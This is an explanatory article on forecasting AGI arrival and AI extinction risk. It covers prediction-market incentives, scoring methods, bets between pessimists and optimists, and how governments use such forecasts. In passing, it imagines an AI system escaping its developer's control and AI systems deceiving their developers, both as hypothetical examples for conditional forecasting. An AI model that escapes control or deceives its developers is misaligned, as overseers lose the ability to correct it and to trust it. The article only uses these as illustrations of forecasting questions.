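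Exchanges can also pay interest on the money they hold. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. If the interest matched what traders could earn elsewhere, the range would close. Maresca (2026) tested the idea in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using language models as traders and comparing four-day markets with two-year markets. The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points of bias, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points Page and Clemen found in real markets. Interest recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%.

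That is encouraging, but simulated traders may be more rational than real ones. When Maresca wrote, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and resolved since the exchanges began paying interest. The interest rate also matters, because a trader who could earn 7% in shares gives up about 3% a year even when the exchange pays 4%. Over ten years, that gap would still allow stable prices of up to roughly 27 cents for the event with a 2% chance. Interest may also be unavailable on AI questions. The markets Polymarket lists as eligible for its 4% reward concern elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine.

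Metaculus users have no money at stake, so none of this applies to them directly. They do have to wait for their scores, but a wait of about two years made no clear difference to accuracy in Open Philanthropy's tournament. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) found no clear link between the length of the wait and accuracy in 743 forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their own grants, but suggests that staff may have attempted long-range forecasts only when the question looked easy. Only 13% of these forecasts looked four or more years ahead.

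Two years is a short horizon for an AGI forecast. In December 2026, Metaculus' median date for AGI was more than three years away, and in October the crowd gave a 25% chance that AGI would not arrive by October 2036.

### Nobody can collect on extinction

A bet that humanity will go extinct can never pay the person who wins it. Scores have the same flaw, because someone has to be alive to publish them. A forecaster who believes q and reports p normally expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The first term covers the case in which the event happens, and after extinction nobody computes a score. This leaves

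(1 − q)p²

which is lowest at p = 0 for any q below 1. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.063 if she reports 30% and a perfect zero if she reports 0%.

In a prediction market, a "Yes" share on extinction is worthless to anyone who plans to hold it to the end, while a "No" share pays $1 in every future where money is still useful. The price of "Yes" should therefore fall to nearly zero, however worried traders are. But if the market takes ten years to resolve, the price of "Yes" could be anywhere up to 32 cents, because nobody would pay more than 68 cents now for $1 in ten years. Traders' beliefs about extinction therefore can't be inferred from a price in this range.

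On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, based on 168 forecasters. They may well have reported what they believe, because they won't be scored for years, a few points are a weak reason to lie, and many users care about the subject and want the forecast to be useful. But the rules give them no reason to report a higher number if they believe one, or to work hard on the answer. The 1% is best read as an opinion poll of 168 unpaid people who chose to respond.

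Related questions also can't be scored if humans go extinct. For example, the median forecast for the human population five years after AGI was 8.79 billion, from 41 forecasters, but the scoring rewards them for forecasting the population on the assumption that people survive.

### Paying the pessimist first

One solution is to give the person who expects extinction their money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth".

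This fixes the payout problem, since Yudkowsky gets the money while he can still use it and Caplan collects only if humanity survives. But the probability the bet implies depends on how much Yudkowsky discounts the future. If he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would need to put the chance of doom above 50% to come out ahead. If he discounted the future by 2% a year, 35% would be enough. At 5.5%, he would break even with no risk of doom, because $100 doubles in 13 years at that rate. Caplan therefore calls it mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below 5.5%.

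The bet is also an unsecured loan, so the optimist must trust the pessimist to save enough to repay it. This may be why such bets are rare. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that only one other person, Greg Colbourn, has tried to make the same bet with him, for $250. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes Colbourn's largest bet of this kind. His opponent, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe twice that, adjusted for inflation.

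These bets show that a few people have staked money on their fears, but they do not produce a crowd forecast. That would require many pessimists to borrow from strangers at interest rates that varied with the perceived risk.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly split proven forecasters into teams that cannot confer, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score a 25-year forecast within days, so they can reward forecasters even on questions about human extinction.

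The method assumes that the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to work out the answer carefully yourself. Karger and colleagues warn that teams could instead collude or settle on an easy guess that they expect others to make, and that organisers must design the rules to prevent this. They call the result a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it also improved forecasts that people can check.

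Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone makes, which is a serious limitation for forecasts about AI. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.3% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone rewarded for predicting that median would have earned a perfect score by answering 2.3%, even though AI later reached the gold-medal standard.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more elaborate version. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment that depends on whether she moved the forecast closer to the final one:

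payment = r ln(p/p′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

Here p′ is the forecast before hers, p is her own and r is the final one. If she raises the forecast from 5% to 10% and the final forecast is 12%, she gains 0.036. If the final forecast is 5%, she loses 0.017. The final forecast is the best available substitute for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is.

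The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. These conditions fit AI risk poorly, because people who disagree about extinction often start from different beliefs about how AI will behave, and many have read the same arguments. Markets with real outcomes also work best under some of these conditions, but the outcome eventually exposes a shared error, whereas nothing does so in a self-resolving market.

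*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, raises two further objections. A manipulator who happened to forecast last could distort the rewards, so if manipulators made up a tenth of the participants, they would have about a one-in-ten chance of setting the answer. The design also depends on later forecasters knowing more than earlier ones. If AI could destroy humanity before any new evidence appeared, later forecasters would have no grounds to raise the probability, and those who had warned early would earn nothing. The post still concludes that the design is better than giving up on incentives, because evidence about the danger may well accumulate gradually.

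Another design, used in Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, has a panel of experts in 2100 judge how likely humanity was to survive from 2024 onwards. A correction excludes the panel's own survival as evidence, so a lucky escape would not make the century look safe. The payout therefore depends on how dangerous the period was, but the market's three traders have to wait until 2100 and trust a panel that does not yet exist.

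### Betting on something sooner

The remaining option is to ask about events that people will be around to observe. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet agreed in August 2026. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person put up $240,000 against it. Official statistics can settle the bet without a definition of AGI. At these odds, the first group would profit on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

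The 20% is not quite a probability either, because money may matter less in a world that has suddenly become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to people in that world, MacAskill's side would need a chance of winning above 33% for the bet to be worthwhile. Growth is also only a proxy for AGI. AI could match humans at most tasks years before the economy grew that fast, or without ever causing such growth.

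For extinction, Karger and colleagues suggest clusters of early-warning questions, each clear enough to resolve within a few years and each linked to the long-term danger in a different way. Forecasters can then be rewarded for honest forecasts and get quick feedback, but someone still has to estimate how likely each early warning is to lead to extinction. Suppose a market correctly gives a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030, and that extinction can happen only after such an escape. If two people accept the 10%, but one thinks an escape would lead to extinction 1% of the time and the other thinks 50%, their estimates of extinction are 0.1% and 5%, which differ by a factor of fifty.

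## How are the forecasts used in policy, and should they be?

Governments have to decide on AI policy long before anyone can check whether forecasts of AGI or human extinction were accurate. Official papers seem to rarely cite the forecasting platforms on AI. Think tanks, campaigners and grant-makers use the forecasts much more.

### What governments have cited

The clearest case is the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, prepared in 2023 by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. It is a review of evidence rather than a statement of policy. It notes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068, and that some public surveys and prediction platforms expected AGI "much sooner". For the platforms, it cites Metaculus' question on weakly general AI but gives no date from it. It concludes only that experts disagree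 widely and that AGI is not inevitable. The comparison between the surveys and Metaculus is loose, because the Metaculus criteria are much easier to meet than human-level AI.

The British authors also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", partly because it can miss the effects of law and public attitudes. They doubted that a focus on AGI was productive, since an AI system can be dangerous without matching humans at everything. Instead, they offered ministers five scenarios for 2030. People across government have used these scenarios widely, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates them.

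Politicians also quote AGI dates that don't come from forecasting platforms. On 3 February 2026, Lord Ranger told the House of Lords that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026). He gave no source, and moved on to what the government was doing for small AI businesses. Twelve days earlier, Lord Pitkeathley had cited *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, when he asked how Britain was preparing (Hansard, 2026).

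The 2026 edition of the international scientific report on AI safety bases its outlook for 2030 on trends, expert surveys and four scenarios developed with the OECD. In one survey, the median probability given to AI soon making six years' worth of progress in two was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report presents this gap as evidence of disagreement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the US think tank RAND began on its own initiative, goes further than any of these documents. It describes how Metaculus' median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. It concludes that AGI deserves contingency plans now, but warns against planning around a single date. By December 2026 the median was April 2030, about three years earlier than the date in the report.

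The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says such citations are rare partly because officials want forecasts from the kinds of experts they normally rely on, and platforms seldom attract those experts. The institute runs expert panels, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the British and international reports are consistent with it.

### Advocates and funders

Metaculus has tried to make its forecasts more useful for policy. In 2023 it held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute to find US policies that would reduce the risk from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, and teams then forecast how government policies or agreements between AI companies would affect those developments.

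On one question, forecasters put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered the average question, so one or two of them could account for much of a gap that size. Metaculus itself said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes crowd forecasting for US intelligence generally, not specifically for AI. US intelligence agencies had already paid for large forecasting tournaments, but the organisers chose questions that were easy to write and settle over more relevant ones. Attempts to bring probabilities into analysts' work then failed, largely because of internal politics. The paper recommends having the officials who will use the forecasts help write the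 questions, and reviewing afterwards whether the answers affected any decision. Those reviews would supply evidence that is mostly missing today.

Funders have less trouble with internal politics. Alexander observes that the effective altruists who work on AI safety are easy to persuade to take forecasts seriously, unlike politicians. Effective altruists have also paid for much of the forecasting field. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, puts their spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million and argues that the money has produced little of use.

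In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a commenter says that British ministerial teams, US officials, AI companies and large philanthropic funds have all used forecasting, but cites no documents. The Forecasting Research Institute says most of its own influence is confidential. One of its public examples is a grant programme for better AI benchmarks. The XPT partly inspired the programme because its participants expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years. These forecasts affected spending, but they came from a tournament of invited forecasters rather than an open platform.

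### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they say a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a bare number doesn't provide one.

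A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events. Car insurers do this with records of thousands of drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have looked at the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

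Forecasters can rely on a tested theory when they have no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. No comparable theory exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out the XPT's median forecasts, where extinction means a population below 5,000 and catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years:

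| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how AI might kill everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor considered those reasons no better grounded than ordinary speculation.

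### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trusting the forecaster with the best record can't settle the disagreement when the events are rare. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters know every true probability. The first always reports it, and the second does too unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold.

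Her habit affects only one question in a hundred, and it barely worsens her score on those. Averaged over all questions, her log score is worse by about 0.000025. Luck moves each score by a few tenths, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

The number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Checking only her calibration on rare events would take fewer. If she gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be strong evidence that her forecasts were too high, because at least one would happen 95% of the time if 1% were right. So the error is detectable in principle. The more serious objection is that nobody can assemble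 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a good record on rare bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, and unsure forecasters have reason to answer on the high side because the log score's penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited. The first reason is plausible, but the second fails for extinction itself, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

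Policymakers might misinterpret even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Verbal scales also lose information. On the scale reproduced in the UK government paper, "remote chance" means anything from 0 to 5%, which covers both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

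### What a government would use instead

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, replies that policy debates already rest on unstated probabilities. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction from AI must think the risk is large enough to matter, and one who dismisses the subject must think it is negligible. Writing the numbers down shows where people disagree, even if all the numbers are wrong. He compares this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

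The comparison with inflation forecasting supports recording what people believe, but it does not show that those beliefs are accurate. Inflation forecasters learn their errors within a year or so, so central banks can see which of them to trust. Karger concedes much of this and agrees that officials find it hard to rely on a number from a "black box" when they could have an analyst's reasons.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that probabilities too unreliable to justify restricting AI are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asks why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because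 it is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

How much precision a government needs also depends on the decision. If a safety rule is justified whenever the risk of extinction exceeds 0.1%, both XPT medians are high enough to justify it. If the threshold is 1%, only the experts' median is. When the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite an eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk.

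Using a low estimate as a reason to do nothing can make the estimate too low. Some XPT teams argued that the risk was small because governments would regulate AI successfully, so a government that decided not to regulate because of the 0.38% estimate would remove one of the reasons for it.

Waiting for evidence may not help much either. In a follow-up study, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI, who put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and 11 sceptics, who put it at about 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work and discussion, their estimates had barely changed. They expected even the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Much of their dispute was about timing, since over the next thousand years the worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave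 30%.

Narayanan and Kapoor give their current position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The emphasis on resilience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument, since resilience is useful across a wide range of risk estimates.

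### Whether the critique reaches AGI dates

Much of the argument against extinction probabilities does not apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power and benchmark scores, and people can score the forecasts afterwards, which would be impossible after extinction. Scoring also reveals bias, as it did when forecasters repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor accept using forecasts of AI progress in policy, especially where the policy is cheap or easy to justify.

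Narayanan and Kapoor object here to the definitions. They cite a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but think that passing such exams is little evidence that AI could replace workers, let alone threaten anyone.

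RAND distinguishes three events that a date might refer to: a developer has a system with the ability, businesses use it widely, and its effects show up in jobs or national security. Factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the lag for AI is hard to guess. Metaculus' general AI question concerns the first event, so its April 2030 median is relevant to a government worried about dangerous abilities, which can do harm before most businesses use them. The median is a poor guide to when a government will need to retrain workers.

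RAND researchers report that participants' advice in 2024 policy exercises varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The researchers would rather tie action to things a government can observe. They say officials should drop plans that assume AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or does more than half of AI research.

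If officials began to act on a prediction market's AGI date, an AI company or investor could profit from shifting it. RAND researchers warn that a wealthy participant can easily move long-term markets that have few traders. Doing so might cost little compared with the value of a favourable law.

### What would happen if a law passed

A government can't decide what to do from a date or a risk estimate alone, so RAND researchers recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a platform might ask for the chance of an AI disaster if a safety law passes and the chance if it doesn't. A minister who reads the difference as the effect of the law could be badly wrong.

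In half of 1,000 hypothetical futures, AI systems show warning signs, such as deceiving their developers. Legislators respond to the warnings, so the law passes in 80% of the futures with warning signs and 20% of those without. The law halves the risk of disaster, from 10% to 5% where there are warnings and from 2% to 1% where there are none.

| | Futures with the law | Disasters | Futures without the law | Disasters |
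|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 400 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| No warning signs | 100 | 1 | 400 | 8 |
| Total | 500 | 21 | 500 | 18 |

Suppose a law would halve the risk of disaster, from 6% if it passed in no possible future to 3% if it passed in all of them. Accurate forecasts could still make the law look harmful, with a risk of 4.2% given that it passes and 3.6% given that it doesn't, because legislators mostly pass it when the danger is already high.

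A prediction market cannot directly produce the second pair of numbers. It refunds bets on the condition that doesn't come true and pays out the others based on what happened, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The workshop's 51% and 68% may have the same flaw, since the state of the AI industry affects which hardware policies governments choose.

In the invented case, the solution is to ask separately about futures with and without warning signs. The law then halves the risk in each. Real cases may involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could work through all of them at modest cost, although someone still has to identify the right factors. About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly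 worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

The institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. They can repeat this as often as they like to find the decision's true effect and compare it with the forecast, whereas a government can't replay a year with and without an AI law.
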